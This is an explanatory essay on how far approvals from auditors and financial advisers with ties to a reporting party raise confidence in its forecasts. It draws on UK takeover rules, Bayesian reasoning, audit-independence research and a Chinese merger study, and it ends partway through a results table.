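# How credible are self-reported forecasts when their verifiers are not independent?

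## What can a verifier say about a forecast, and what makes a verifier independent?

A self-reported forecast is a claim that a company or other body, the reporting party, makes about the future of its own performance or systems. Companies forecast their profits, finance ministries forecast their deficits, and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) forecast what their next systems will be able to do. The reporting party usually knows the subject better than anyone else and usually gains if others believe the forecast, so regulators and investors often look for a verifier. A verifier is an outside party that checks the forecast, such as an auditor, a financial adviser, a rating agency or an AI evaluator. The reporting party commonly chooses and pays the verifier.

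The value of a verifier's check depends on exactly what the verifier approved, which is often narrower than it looks, and on whether anything in the verifier's position could have biased its judgement. Takeover and audit rules have addressed both questions for decades, starting with company profits.

### A forecast of £10 million

Suppose a company facing a takeover bid announces on 15 October that it will earn £10 million in the calendar year. Its half-yearly report shows £5.2 million to the end of June, and its internal accounts show another £1.6 million for July and August. The directors expect the remaining £3.2 million from September to December. The figures are invented, but the timetable follows an illustration in the Financial Reporting Council's *Standards for Investment Reporting 3000* (2020), the UK standard for accountants who report publicly on profit forecasts.

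An auditor of last year's accounts can inspect invoices, count stock and ask a bank to confirm a balance. In October, no such evidence exists for December's sales. There is evidence for the assumptions behind a sales forecast, but the audit firm BDO notes in *Examination of Prospective Financial Information* that it is mostly about the future too, and therefore speculative. It can also be thin. In a sample letter in the UK standard, the directors assume that sales will rise by 5% in the last quarter, and 2 percentage points of that rise come from price increases that rest on preliminary talks with three large customers. An accountant can confirm that the talks took place, but neither the accountant nor the company yet knows what the customers will pay in December.

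Other assumptions depend on what the directors intend to do, such as opening two shops before the year ends. The Financial Reporting Council treats the directors' own statements of intent as a particularly important source of evidence for these assumptions, so the verifier relies on evidence from the party it is checking. More generally, a practitioner ordinarily understands the subject less deeply than the party responsible for it, according to guidance in the handbook of the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB, 2021).

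### Four statements a verifier could sign

A verifier could endorse four different statements about the £10 million. The narrowest is that the stated sales growth, prices and costs give £3.2 million for the last four months. Anyone with the spreadsheet can check that arithmetic by recalculating.

A verifier who makes a statement about the assumptions goes further, by saying that 5% growth is reasonable to expect. That takes judgement, and two competent accountants may disagree.

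A statement about care concerns how people made the forecast: whether the right managers took part, whether the board had time to consider the figure, and whether anyone tested what happens if a shop opens late. A statement about the outcome would be that the company will earn £10 million. Nobody can attest to that in October, and a verifier who tried would be making a second forecast.

A forecast can easily pass on one of the four and fail on another. Its arithmetic can be flawless while its assumptions are absurd, and a careful forecast can turn out wrong because a customer goes bankrupt. The UK standard explicitly accepts that a forecast may have been properly compiled even if it misses the eventual result. Likewise, a company that achieves the £10 million it forecast has not necessarily prepared the forecast well.

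A forecast can be honest and still lack reasonable grounds. In its hostile bid for the chocolate maker Cadbury, Kraft said publicly that it would keep open a British factory that Cadbury had planned to close, then reversed itself a week after the offer closed. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, the Takeover Panel, the UK's bid regulator, accepted that Kraft had believed the statement but criticised it for speaking without knowing the details of the closure programme. The Panel's rules now require a bidder's statement of intention to be accurate when made and to have reasonable grounds.

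### What the UK rules require

The Takeover Code governs bids for UK-registered companies whose shares trade on British markets. Its Rule 28 covers profit forecasts by the target company and by a bidder that offers its own shares as payment. It exempts a bidder that pays cash, presumably because shareholders who take cash have no stake in that bidder's later profits. The rule normally still applies if the forecast is called a "target" or a "budget", unless the statement is clearly only aspirational.

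Under the wording that the Takeover Panel adopted in July 2013, a new forecast for the current year, published during a bid, needs two reports. The company's reporting accountant, an accountancy firm engaged for the purpose, must give its opinion that the forecast is "properly compiled on the basis stated" and follows the company's accounting policies. The company's financial adviser, ordinarily an investment bank, must give its opinion that the company prepared the forecast "with due care and consideration". The Panel could have divided the work differently, as the earlier rule for statements of a merger's expected benefits did. That rule, which the Panel set out in its 2012 consultation, had both accountants and advisers report on care.

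Neither report covers the outcome, and the directors, not the verifiers, remain responsible for the assumptions. Under the Code, the directors must publish the principal assumptions, make them specific, and separate those that management can influence from those it cannot. They may not assume that their own estimates are generally accurate, which would make the forecast true by assumption.

To report that a forecast is "properly compiled" under the Financial Reporting Council's standard, an accountant studies the business and its budgeting, recomputes the forecast from the disclosed assumptions, compares those assumptions with the directors' own analysis, and examines any past figures in the forecast. But the accountant gives no opinion on whether the assumptions are appropriate and, under the standard's model engagement letter, does not independently verify or audit them. The accountant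 checks only whether the directors have left out any assumptions and whether any material ones appear unrealistic. A company therefore has wide latitude to publish a forecast that is not likely to come true, as long as it does not appear unrealistic.

An accountant who finds an unrealistic assumption raises it with the directors and, if they do not resolve it, issues no report. The Code accepts only a positive, unmodified opinion, so the company must then amend the forecast or leave it out. Shareholders therefore see only approvals, and they cannot tell a forecast that barely passed from one that passed easily. The check works by making companies change or drop forecasts, and outsiders cannot count those cases.

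In the standard's model letter to the accountant, the directors state that they believe the results are likely to be achieved. In the model report to shareholders, however, the accountant expresses no opinion on whether actual profits will match the forecast and warns that they may differ materially.

The Panel will also normally waive both outside reports, and accept confirmations from the directors alone, if the forecast is for a period that ends more than 15 months after publication. The Takeover Panel's *Profit Forecasts and Quantified Financial Benefits Statements* (2013), a set of slides on the new regime, lists long-term forecasts among the "less contentious" ones. They may be less contentious in bids, but the waiver removes outside checking at about the point where the reporting party has most room to be wrong. The Panel partly offsets this by requiring a company with a long-term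 forecast to publish one for every year in between, and the nearest of these may need both reports.

The same slides show that the Panel's requirements depend on the forecaster's motive. If the company published its forecast before any bidder approached it, it can usually repeat the figure with directors' confirmations. If the managers are trying to buy the company themselves, the Panel gives no such relief for forecasts of up to 15 months, because managers who want to buy cheaply have a reason to forecast too low. According to Slaughter and May's *A Guide to Takeovers in the United Kingdom* (2026), the same two-report scheme, with the same kinds of exception, is current law.

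### ISAE 3400 and the American rule

Outside UK bids, accountants can use ISAE 3400, the international standard for examining prospective financial information, which includes forecasts and projections. *Chapters 14 & 16*, a set of audit study notes, explains that a forecast rests on what management expects to happen, while a projection rests on a hypothetical case, such as a factory that the company may never build. According to BDO, the accountant in such an examination gives an opinion on whether the company properly prepared the figures from the stated assumptions. The accountant then adds a negative statement about the assumptions, that nothing has come to light to suggest they fail to provide a reasonable basis.

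The strength of that negative statement depends on how thoroughly the accountant checked. A verifier's formal statement of how much confidence its work supports, and in what, is called assurance. The IAASB handbook separates reasonable assurance, the higher grade, from limited assurance. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner must evaluate the reporting party's relevant internal controls and do more than ask whether they are in place. For limited assurance, asking how the party prepared the information may be enough. The UK accountant offers reasonable assurance, but only on compilation. The international form also covers the assumptions, in weaker words. The accountant doesn't vouch for the result in either form. The international form has spread beyond profit forecasts. A document on the website of XRB, New Zealand's standard-setter for financial reporting, names ISAE 3400 as the source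 of key concepts for validating forecasts of greenhouse gas emissions.

American regulators long preferred to keep forecasts out of official filings. Sommer (1974), then a commissioner of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), recalled in a speech that a former chairman had suggested the agency consider abandoning its "historic antagonism" to forward-looking data. The SEC did abandon it, and Item 10(b) of Regulation S-K, its policy on projections in company filings, allows management to present its good-faith assessment of future performance if that assessment has a reasonable basis. A record of past forecasting helps to show such a basis, but the SEC does not always require one. According to *(Non-)SPAC Rules* (2024), a post on TheCorporateCounsel.net, the SEC added in January 2024 that companies must clearly distinguish projections that are not based on past results or operations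 from those that are.

Under Item 10(b), an outside review is optional and counts as "additional support" for the forecast's reasonable basis. If management includes a report of the review in a filing, it should also disclose the reviewer's qualifications, the extent of the review and the relationship between the reviewer and the company. The SEC therefore does not bar reviewers with ties to the company, and investors must decide how much to discount the review because of those ties.

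### Scoring a forecast after the date has passed

The resolution of a forecast is the decision, made after the year ends, about whether it came true. For profit forecasts, that decision is normally based on the audited accounts, as long as the company still reports on the same basis. Three measures describe a forecaster's record. Forecast error is the gap between the outcome and the forecast, usually as a share of the forecast. Forecast bias is the average of those errors, counting them as positive or negative, and shows whether forecasts tend to be too high or too low. The hit rate is the share of forecasts whose stated target was met.

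Take a company that forecasts £10 million in each of four years.

| Year | Forecast (£m) | Outcome (£m) | Forecast error | Target met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 10.1 | +1% | Yes |
| 2 | 10.0 | 10.2 | +2% | Yes |
| 3 | 10.0 | 10.1 | +1% | Yes |
| 4 | 10.0 | 6.0 | −40% | No |

The company met three of its four forecasts, a hit rate of 75%. The errors sum to −36%, so the bias, which is their average, is −9%. Outcomes fell 9% short of the forecasts on average, even though the company met most of them. The average error is 11% if we ignore the signs, so that misses in opposite directions don't cancel.

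If the same company forecast £6 million every year and its earnings were unchanged, its hit rate would rise to 100%, but its bias would swing to about +52%, and the forecasts would be nearly useless as predictions. This could happen in practice, since the Financial Reporting Council (2020), in its companion standard on merger benefits, describes a prudent discount on the estimate as generally accepted. A high hit rate can therefore come from foresight or from low targets, and a study that reports only hit rates has to rule out low targets. The problem is greatest where forecasters lose money only if they fall short, as with the performance commitments that sellers give in Chinese mergers.

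Readers would learn a good deal from a forecaster's past errors, but they seldom see them. Under the UK standard, if a company prepares forecasts regularly, the accountant considers how close earlier ones came to the results, but the model report to shareholders has no place for what the accountant finds. The Code is stricter about statements of intention. Twelve months after the bid, or at the end of another period that the bidder named, the bidder must state publicly whether it did what it said it would do.

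### Independence and the ties that reduce it

A verifier is independent if it has no ties to the reporting party, either in fact or in the eyes of a reasonable outsider. A tie is a financial, professional or personal link that could influence the verifier's judgement. This two-part test comes from audit law. The SEC (2021) requires accountants to be independent of their audit clients "both in fact and in appearance", and it restricts financial, employment and business relationships between them. The test includes appearance because outsiders cannot observe an auditor's state of mind, whereas a shareholding or a consulting contract leaves a record. An auditor with a tie may still judge honestly. Independence removes one reason to doubt a verifier's judgement, but an independent verifier may still be lazy or incompetent.

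The main ties are these:

- Fees. The reporting party pays the verifier, and the pay may depend on the result. UK rules treat the second arrangement as the more serious: as Slaughter and May explain, an adviser whom the target will reward if the bid fails normally cannot act as the target's independent adviser.
- Hope of future work. A firm that earns little from reporting on one forecast may want the next audit or the next deal. The hope appears in no contract, so it is hard to disclose or prohibit.
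- Equity. A verifier that owns shares in the company gains when the market believes the forecast.
- Earlier employment. A partner who used to work in the company's finance department is checking the work of former colleagues. The prospect of a job there has a similar effect.
- Checking one's own advice. A firm that helped to build the forecast would have to find fault with itself. The SEC asks in particular whether a relationship or service places accountants in the position of auditing their own work.
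- Familiarity. Long acquaintance makes awkward questions harder to ask. SEC staff guidance, which Deloitte reproduces, treats frequent gifts and entertainment as possible signs of a close personal relationship that impairs independence.

These ties vary in visibility and strength, and a rule that catches one can miss another. The SEC's general standard addresses this by having the agency consider every relationship between accountant and client, including those unrelated to the audit. Of the two UK verifiers, the accountant declares itself independent of the company in the model report, while the adviser who reports on whether the forecast was prepared with care is the company's own. When Slaughter and May describe the independence of a target's adviser, they mean independence from the bidder. However, HSF Kramer point out that financial advisers are also responsible to the Panel for guiding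 their clients on what they publish during a bid, and the Panel may call them to account.

### Ties between one verifier and another

Each of the six ties above links a verifier to the party it checks and pushes the verifier towards the forecast that party wants. Verifiers can also have ties to each other. For example, an accountancy firm and an investment bank may have worked together on five earlier deals for five different clients. This is called a repeated partnership, and it can exist even if neither firm has dealt with the present company before.

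The UK procedure includes some contact between the accountant and the adviser. Before finalising its opinion, the accountant must consider what the adviser's report on care implies for that opinion. When agreeing the terms of the job, it also considers whether it will need access to the adviser's work. The model report has optional wording in which the accountant declares independence of the sponsor or nominated adviser, the firm that guides a company through the stock exchange's rules. So the standard-setters were aware of possible links between verifiers, but the wording does not make clear whether a history of shared deals would count against the declaration.

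The effect of such a link is harder to predict. Two firms that know each other's methods may share doubts sooner and notice when the other's work is weaker than usual. They may also stop checking each other, so that shareholders get the benefit of only one examination despite seeing two signatures. A link between verifiers can also indirectly link one of them to the reporting party. The bank wants the deal to go through, and if it recommends the accountant to its clients, the accountant has a reason to keep the bank content. The accountant could still truthfully report that it holds no shares in the company, never worked for it and expects no further business from it.

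## How much should a tied verifier's approval raise confidence in a forecast?

An approval is evidence about a forecast, and its weight depends on how readily the verifier would also have approved a forecast that was going to fail. A verifier that signs everything gives readers no information, however expert it may be. Bayes' rule, the formula in probability theory for revising a belief when new evidence arrives, turns this into a calculation. It is easiest to use with odds, meaning the chance that something will happen divided by the chance that it won't:

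odds after approval = odds before approval × (approval rate for forecasts that will come true ÷ approval rate for forecasts that will fail)

Statisticians call the ratio in brackets the likelihood ratio. If it equals 1, approval changes nothing, and the further it rises above 1, the more confidence approval should add. Simunic and Stein (1986), in *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing*, applied the same rule to company accounts, arguing that an auditor's brand name changes readers' estimate of the chance that the accounts contain a serious error.

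### Three verifiers and one forecast

Suppose a forecast has a 65% chance of coming true before any verifier looks at it, perhaps because about that share of similar companies reached their past targets. The odds are 65 to 35, or 1.86. The 65% and the approval rates below are hypothetical.

An independent verifier approves 90% of the forecasts that will come true and 40% of those that will fail. The likelihood ratio is 90 ÷ 40, or 2.25, so approval raises the odds from 1.86 to 4.18 and the probability from 65% to about 81%. The verifier refuses 10% of the forecasts that will come true and 60% of those that will fail, so a refusal lowers the odds to 0.31 and the probability to about 24%.

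The table compares this verifier with two others, both with ties to the company. One approves almost everything, and the other knows the company's business much better.

| Verifier | Approves if the forecast will come true | Approves if it will fail | Chance after approval | Chance after refusal | Share of all forecasts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 90% | 40% | 81% | 24% | 27.5% |
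| Tied | 99% | 85% | 68% | 11% | 5.9% |
| Tied but better informed | 95% | 45% | 80% | 14% | 22.5% |

Approval by the tied verifier adds only about 3 percentage points to the original 65%, while approval by the independent one adds 16. But a refusal by the tied verifier lowers confidence more than a refusal by the independent one, because a verifier with strong reasons to approve has probably seen something serious if it refuses. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, made this point about foreign policy, building on a 1985 model by Calvert. She argued that an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser can alert a leader to dangers in a way that neutral advice cannot.

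Such refusals are rare, though. The tied verifier refuses 15% of the forecasts that will fail, compared with 60% for the independent one. In UK takeovers, only the directors and their advisers see refusals, so shareholders miss the most informative response a tied verifier can give.

Bias raises a verifier's approval rates both for forecasts that will succeed and for those that will fail, while knowledge widens the gap between the two rates. The better-informed verifier may know that a large customer plans to leave, so it catches forecasts that an outsider would pass. Its approval is therefore worth nearly as much as the independent verifier's. To match it, the better-informed verifier would have to approve no more than about 42% of the forecasts that will fail.

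Knowledge can make up for only a limited amount of bias. Migrow, Park and Squintani (2025), in *The Choice of Political Advisors*, modelled a leader who can consult a loyal but poorly informed adviser, a well-informed adviser with different aims, or both. In their model, the informed adviser is worth consulting until his bias grows too large, at which point the leader should replace him with the loyal one.

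In the same model, adding verifiers can make advice less honest, so the leader may do better to consult the informed adviser alone. An adviser who wants a slightly higher figure than the leader does will still tell the truth if a lie would push the decision too far even for him. When the leader also listens to someone else, each adviser's message moves the decision less, and a small lie becomes more attractive. This result carries over only to verifiers who care where the decision ends up, because a verifier that only wants to keep its fee has no reason to worry about pushing too far.

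Readers of a real forecast do not know the verifier's approval rates. They would have to estimate them from its record, including its refusals, most of which they cannot see. Even the most careful verifier will approve some forecasts that fail because of later events nobody could have foreseen.

### The client's fees against the verifier's reputation

A verifier may lose a client by refusing approval, but it may also lose other clients if they find out that it approved wrongly. In *Auditor size and audit quality*, DeAngelo (1981) used the risk of losing other clients to explain why some auditors are more trustworthy than others. She defined audit quality as the market's estimate of the chance that an auditor will both discover a breach in a client's accounting system and report it.

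In a companion paper of the same year, which Simunic and Stein summarise, DeAngelo traced the pressure on auditors to the cost of learning a new client's business. Auditors compete for the client by charging less than their costs in the first year, then recover the loss through higher fees later. If the client leaves unexpectedly, the auditor loses those later profits, which gives the client bargaining power. But the auditor earns similar profits from its other clients, and these act as a "collateral bond" because the auditor could lose them by cheating for one client.

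In a simple form, a verifier that cares only about money gains by approving a forecast it disbelieves when:

K > p × R

Here K is the profit the verifier expects to lose by refusing, p is the chance that outsiders will discover the bad approval and blame the verifier for it, and R is what the verifier would then lose in other business, fines and damages. Suppose refusing would cost each of two firms £200,000. If the larger firm would lose £3 million when exposed, approval pays only if p is below about 7%. If the smaller firm would lose £300,000, approval pays if p is below about 67%. For this reason, DeAngelo expected larger audit firms to be more independent.

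Simunic and Stein objected that nobody had shown auditors face a significant learning curve. They also found the link between a large bond and the chance of discovering a breach very vague. Having more to lose gives a firm a stronger reason to report the breaches it finds, but doesn't necessarily make it more likely to find them.

K can be large for the people who make the decision even when it is tiny for the firm. Reynolds and Francis (2000) calculated in *Does Size Matter?* that the largest client of each "Big Five" accounting firm accounted for less than 0.2% of the total sales of the companies that the firm audited. In a local office, the average client accounted for about 8%. Local offices sign the audit reports, and losing a large client can mean staff cuts and lower pay for partners.

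R may also rise with the client's importance, because a failed audit of a prominent company does more damage. Reynolds and Francis tested which effect was stronger among 2,439 American companies with losses or negative cash flow. They looked at going-concern opinions, in which an auditor warns of substantial doubt that a company can stay in business for the next year. They found no sign of leniency, as clients that mattered more to the local office were more likely to get a warning.

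That result should be read with some care. The researchers measured a client's importance by dividing the logarithm of its sales by the sum of the logarithms for all the office's clients. Logarithms compress differences in size, so the measure depends heavily on how many clients the office has. Francis also sent the draft to the SEC while it was considering a ban on consulting by auditors, and he held a professorship named after KPMG, one of the five firms in the study. Readers should know about that tie, though it does not make the finding wrong.

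### Why a bad approval is hard to prove

The inequality depends heavily on p, the chance of exposure, which is likely to be small for forecasts because the verifier can blame a failed forecast on bad luck, often correctly. *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) shows in a model of market insiders that such noise lets dishonest people mislead investors repeatedly "without ever being fully found out".

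The hypothetical verifiers show how slowly a track record distinguishes an independent verifier from a tied one. Of the forecasts that the independent verifier approves, 81% come true, compared with 68% for the tied one. If a reader thinks a verifier is equally likely to be either type, seeing one of its approved forecasts fail should raise the chance that it is tied only to about 62%. Ten approved forecasts are also too few to tell which type it is. At least eight of the ten would come true about 70% of the time for the independent verifier and about a third of the time for the tied one. A boom or a recession makes the record even harder to interpret, because it can cause many forecasts to succeed or fail together.

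In *How Do Auditors Behave During Periods of Market Euphoria?*, Leone, Rice and colleagues examined financially distressed internet companies that applied to list their shares on NASDAQ around the time of the dotcom boom. The Big Five audited about 2 such applicants a month before 1999 and about 28 a month from January 1999 to April 2000. Going-concern warnings became much rarer for these companies, although they became more common for other applicants.

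The auditors had a defence, because auditing standards tell them to consider a company's plans for raising money, and a company about to sell shares in a hot market could reasonably expect to have cash. But among the tenth of applicants most likely to deserve a warning, the auditors warned 9%, whereas their earlier practice implied 33%. Over half of the companies in that group that went public left the exchange for negative reasons within four years. Leone and colleagues did not allege that the auditors had broken any standard, and they found no lawsuits against audit firms over these share sales.

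Researchers found that an audit firm was less likely to warn if it had recently earned more from similar clients, a pattern the standards could not justify. They could see this across hundreds of opinions, but an investor in one company could not have proved it about that company's auditor.

Even a warning had limited effect in that market. PricewaterhouseCoopers gave drkoop.com a warning, but the company still sold its shares at $9 in June 1999. The price passed $45 within a month and was around $1 a year after the sale.

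### Bias that the verifier does not notice

The inequality describes a verifier that knows what it believes and decides whether to say so. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) argues that deliberate corruption is probably the exception. People with a stake in a conclusion look for evidence that supports it and judge conflicting evidence more harshly, and they usually believe they are being fair.

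One hypothesis, called "moral seduction", is that an auditor can slide into serious misconduct one year at a time. In the first year, the auditor lets a doubtful accounting practice pass. In the second, it accepts something slightly worse, partly because objecting now would cast doubt on its earlier decision. By the third year, it may approve a clear violation in the hope that the client will fix the problem, and by the fourth it is helping to hide the earlier violations. At each step, objecting has certain and immediate consequences, while the penalty for going along is uncertain and distant. The hypothesis is meant to explain cases such as Enron, whose auditor, Arthur Andersen, approved its accounts before the company collapsed.

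Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested part of this argument on 139 auditors from one large firm. They gave the auditors five cases in which accounting rules provided no clear answer. Half the auditors read that the company had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. Those assigned to the company accepted its accounting 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those assigned to the investor. Both groups were probably stricter than usual, since the consent form mentioned "Auditor independence and bias" and the auditors had recently come from Arthur Andersen, which had shut down after a criminal conviction.

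The 8-point gap is modest. If a tie added 8 points to both of the independent verifier's approval rates, the tied verifier's approval would raise confidence to 79% instead of 81%. But the tie in this experiment was only a statement in a questionnaire, with no real client and no fees, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of years of paid work.

Another experiment by the same researchers showed how hard it is to correct for a bias. Volunteers recruited through newspapers and on campuses acted as agents for the buyer or the seller of a company that experts had valued at $14 million. Each agent then gave a private valuation and earned a bonus if it was close to the experts' figure. The sellers' agents valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million. The buyers' agents believed that their role had lowered their valuations by only $0.13 million.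 The method of payment for the main task had no significant effect on these private valuations.

These agents started as advocates, which an auditor should never be, so they were more like a company's own financial adviser, who under the UK rules reports on the care behind its forecast. The result suggests that such an adviser could sincerely believe in a forecast partly because of whom it works for. Raising R, for example through larger fines, would then have less effect than the inequality predicts, because verifiers who think they are right don't expect anyone to expose them. Sincere belief also makes bias harder to prove, since investigators won't find an email in which the verifier admits to it.

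### Shopping for an approval

A company can get a misleading approval without a biased verifier by asking several independent ones. Suppose three reviewers judge a forecast separately, and each approves 40% of the forecasts that will fail. The chance that all three reject a failing forecast is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%. The company then has a 78% chance of at least one approval, close to its 85% chance with the tied verifier. The 78% would be lower if the reviewers tended to have the same doubts.

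If shareholders see one approval and know that the company would have asked up to three reviewers until one approved, they should raise their confidence in the forecast from 65% to only about 70%. If they also learn that two reviewers refused before the third approved, they should lower their confidence to about 10%. The approving reviewer could be honest in either case, so shareholders need to know how many others the company asked.

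*Bankrupcy, Auditor Switching and Audit Failure* (Lennox, 1998) found that British managers switched auditors to avoid unfavourable reports, a practice known as opinion shopping. The trade publication CFO described another study, in which 142 of the companies went bankrupt. Of these, 45% of the opinion shoppers had received clean opinions beforehand, compared with 19% of the others. The shoppers may have differed in other ways, so shopping may not explain the whole gap.

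### Collusion or shared knowledge

Changing verifiers creates a risk of shopping, but keeping the same one for years is also risky. On the collusion account, a long relationship makes approvals less reliable because each side comes to expect favours from the other and neither wants to end a profitable arrangement. The gradual slide that Moore and colleagues described in 2006 would have the same effect without any explicit agreement. They cited several studies in which auditors' independence and decisions deteriorated as their relationship with the client grew longer.

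On the shared-knowledge account, a long relationship makes approvals more reliable, because the verifier learns where a business is weak and which of its managers' claims to doubt. Lennox's results support this account. He found that switching auditors in itself made audit reports less accurate, because it replaced an established auditor with a less well-informed one. The study in CFO adds that a new auditor still has to recover its start-up costs, so it may give in to pressure more easily than an old one. If so, the pressure to please a client may be greatest at the start of a relationship.

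A high approval rate can result from either collusion or shared knowledge. A colluding verifier refuses few forecasts because it overlooks problems, but a well-informed one may also refuse few because it gets the company to correct them first. Forecast outcomes are better evidence of which explanation is right. If collusion dominates, forecasts approved by long-standing verifiers should fail more often than others, and most errors should be in the direction that suited the reporting party. If shared knowledge dominates, those forecasts should fail less often, and errors in both directions should be smaller.

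The accounts also differ on where a long relationship matters most. Collusion should do the most harm where one client provides much of the verifier's income (high K) and outcomes are noisy (low p). Shared knowledge should help most with businesses that outsiders find hard to understand, and little with forecasts that rest on public data.

Both accounts need adjusting when verifiers have worked together repeatedly. Two firms that have shared earlier deals have a reason to collude in passing a bad forecast only if at least one of them gains from the approval, as a bank does when its fee depends on the deal closing. The knowledge partners share is mainly about each other's methods, not about the company.

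With the earlier numbers, two approvals raise the chance that a forecast holds from 65% to about 90% if both verifiers have the independent verifier's approval rates and make unrelated mistakes. That is optimistic, since both will miss the same unforeseeable events. If the second verifier signs whatever the first has signed, the chance stays at 81%, the same as after one check. A partnership that also makes the first verifier more lenient would push the figure below 81%, while one that helps both firms catch more of the forecasts that will fail could keep it near 90% or raise it further.

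## Are forecasts more accurate when the auditor and the adviser have worked together before?

In theory, approvals from two firms that have worked together before could be worth less than one approval, or nearly as much as two separate ones. Chinese mergers make it possible to measure the effect, because the sellers of a company often promise in writing how much it will earn, an auditor and a financial adviser both work on the deal, and later accounts show whether the company earned that much. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *The effect of auditor's cooperation with independent financial advisors on the reliability of performance commitment*, found that sellers kept their promises more often when the two firms had worked together before. But keeping a promise is not the same as forecasting accurately, and studies of Chinese share offerings suggest the opposite.

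### How a performance commitment works

Under a performance commitment, the sellers are the reporting party because they state the profits their company will earn in the years after the sale. If the company earns less, they must compensate the buyer by paying back cash or shares, as *Performance commitment in M&As and stock price crash risk* explains. The compensation included shares in about 74% of cases in the sample that Lin and colleagues studied.

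The China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC) introduced the system for major restructurings by listed companies in 2008 and removed some of the mandatory provisions in 2014. The parties still tend to sign commitments because buyers want protection and sellers want to signal that their company is good.

Sellers have reasons to promise both more and less than they expect. A higher promise supports a higher price, and the Shenzhen Stock Exchange's guidance on mergers states that high valuations need a matching high commitment. A lower promise reduces the risk of paying compensation. *Make a Promise*, a study of Chinese purchases of private companies, also describes a "two-direction payment" design in some contracts. The buyer presumably pays extra if the company beats its target, which gives sellers another reason to set the target low.

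The CSRC requires the listed buyer to hire an accounting firm and a financial adviser for a major restructuring. The auditor examines the financial statements, while the adviser investigates the company for sale and helps design the deal. So the buyer, rather than the party making the promise, chooses these verifiers. This is better than the arrangement in a UK takeover bid, where the forecasting company hires its own accountant and adviser. However, a buyer's managers may want a deal badly enough to welcome an inflated promise.

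The verifiers' duties also continue after the merger. According to Lin and colleagues, the CSRC can summon them for talks or send them warning letters if profits fall far enough below the promise, and it requires a public apology if profits fall below 80% of the promised amount. These verifiers therefore have more reason than most to fear a bad approval. They also have a reason to prefer modest promises and, later, to accept accounts that show the sellers kept them.

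### What counted as a kept promise and a repeated partnership

Lin and colleagues collected major restructurings from 2009 to 2018 in which the buyer was listed in Shanghai or Shenzhen and the sellers had given a commitment. They excluded financial companies, companies that the exchanges had marked for special treatment, and deals meant to give a private business a backdoor listing. If a buyer made several acquisitions in one year, they kept only the earliest. This left 583 observations from 197 buyers.

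They define a kept promise in two ways. When they introduce the idea, they compare total profit over the commitment period with the total promised, but when they describe their variables, they require profit to reach the promised figure in each accounting year. If sellers promise ¥100 million, ¥120 million and ¥140 million over three years, and their company earns ¥95 million, ¥130 million and ¥140 million, the sellers meet the first definition because the company earned ¥365 million against a promised ¥360 million. They don't meet the second, because profit fell short in the first year. The main results appear to use the yearly definition, which is harder to meet.

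The main partnership variable records whether the auditor and the adviser had worked together before the deal. Lin and colleagues seem to have looked for earlier joint work only within their own sample. If so, two firms that had worked together only on share offerings would count as new partners, and a deal in 2009 could hardly count as a repeated partnership. The analysis allows for differences between years, which should reduce the second problem but not the first.

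Another variable measures how often the two firms had worked together, as the natural logarithm of the number of joint deals plus one. A pair with no earlier joint deal should score 0, the logarithm of 1, and 43.6% of the observations had no repeated partnership. Yet the lowest published value is 0.693, the logarithm of 2, probably because the count includes the present deal. If so, the highest value, 3.045, corresponds to 20 joint deals, or 19 earlier ones. Including the present deal does not change the order of the pairs, but anyone who reads the variable as a count of earlier deals will overcount by one.

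### A gap of ten percentage points

Lin and colleagues do not give separate hit rates for new and repeated pairs of auditors and advisers, but we can estimate them from their published averages. Sellers met 64.8% of their commitments, or about 378 of 583, and missed about 205. The auditor and adviser had worked together before in 56.4% of all cases, including 60% of those where the seller met the commitment and 49% of those where the seller missed it. The approximate numbers are as follows.

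| | Commitment met | Commitment missed | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated partnership | 227 | 100 | 69% |
| No earlier joint deal | 151 | 105 | 59% |

The published correlation between the two variables, 0.106, implies the same gap of about ten percentage points.

Lin and colleagues then used a logit model, a regression for outcomes that either happen or don't. It controlled for features of the buyer and the deal, including the buyer's debt, profitability and ownership, and the form of compensation. The coefficient for a repeated partnership was 0.486, which means the odds of a kept promise were about 1.6 times as high with a repeated partnership as without one. Starting from a hit rate of 59%, that would raise the rate to about 70%, so the controls hardly change the raw gap.

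The estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of about 0.18 and a 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio of roughly 1.1 to 2.3. Across that interval, a hit rate of 59% would rise to between 62% and 77%.

Suppose new and repeated pairs had examined equally good promises, and the partnership had affected only which promises they approved. By Bayes' rule, this odds ratio would then mean that the likelihood ratio for approval by a repeated pair was about 1.6 times that for approval by a new pair. But the data cannot show how strong the evidence from either approval was, because every deal had both verifiers, and deals that the verifiers had stopped would not appear.

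The number of joint deals had a weaker effect, with a coefficient of 0.286 that was significant only at the 10% level. Taken at face value, this means that a pair on its third joint deal had about 22% higher odds of a kept promise than a pair on its first. If shared experience helped, we would expect a clearer benefit from more of it. Perhaps two firms learn most of what they need to know about each other on their first deal, or perhaps having any shared history is a sign of something else, such as being large and busy.

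Three further checks supported the main result. A probit model, which makes slightly different statistical assumptions, gave a similar result. The odds ratio was larger, about 1.9, when Lin and colleagues matched deals that had repeated partnerships with similar deals that did not. They also replaced the yes-or-no outcome with the ratio of actual to promised profit. This ratio was about 9 percentage points higher in deals with a repeated partnership, although the number of joint deals again had no clear effect.

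### Overconfident buyers

Lin and colleagues also concluded that a repeated partnership helps more when the buyer's managers are overconfident. They reasoned that experienced partners restrain managers who would otherwise accept an unrealistic promise. They could not measure confidence directly, so they used the share of executive pay that went to the three best-paid executives, assuming that highly paid managers have a high opinion of themselves. As a check, they instead counted managers as overconfident if the managers' own profit forecast had turned out too high.

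With the pay measure, the effect of a repeated partnership was statistically significant among overconfident managers but not among the others. That alone does not show that the effect differs between the two groups, because one estimate can fall just above the threshold for significance and the other just below it. Testing for a difference requires comparing the two coefficients, which can be done roughly from the published coefficients and test statistics. The difference is significant at the 5% level if its test statistic is at least about 1.96 in absolute value.

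| Measure of overconfidence | Measure of partnership | Overconfident | Others | Test of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive pay | Any earlier joint deal | 0.827 | 0.224 | 1.6 |
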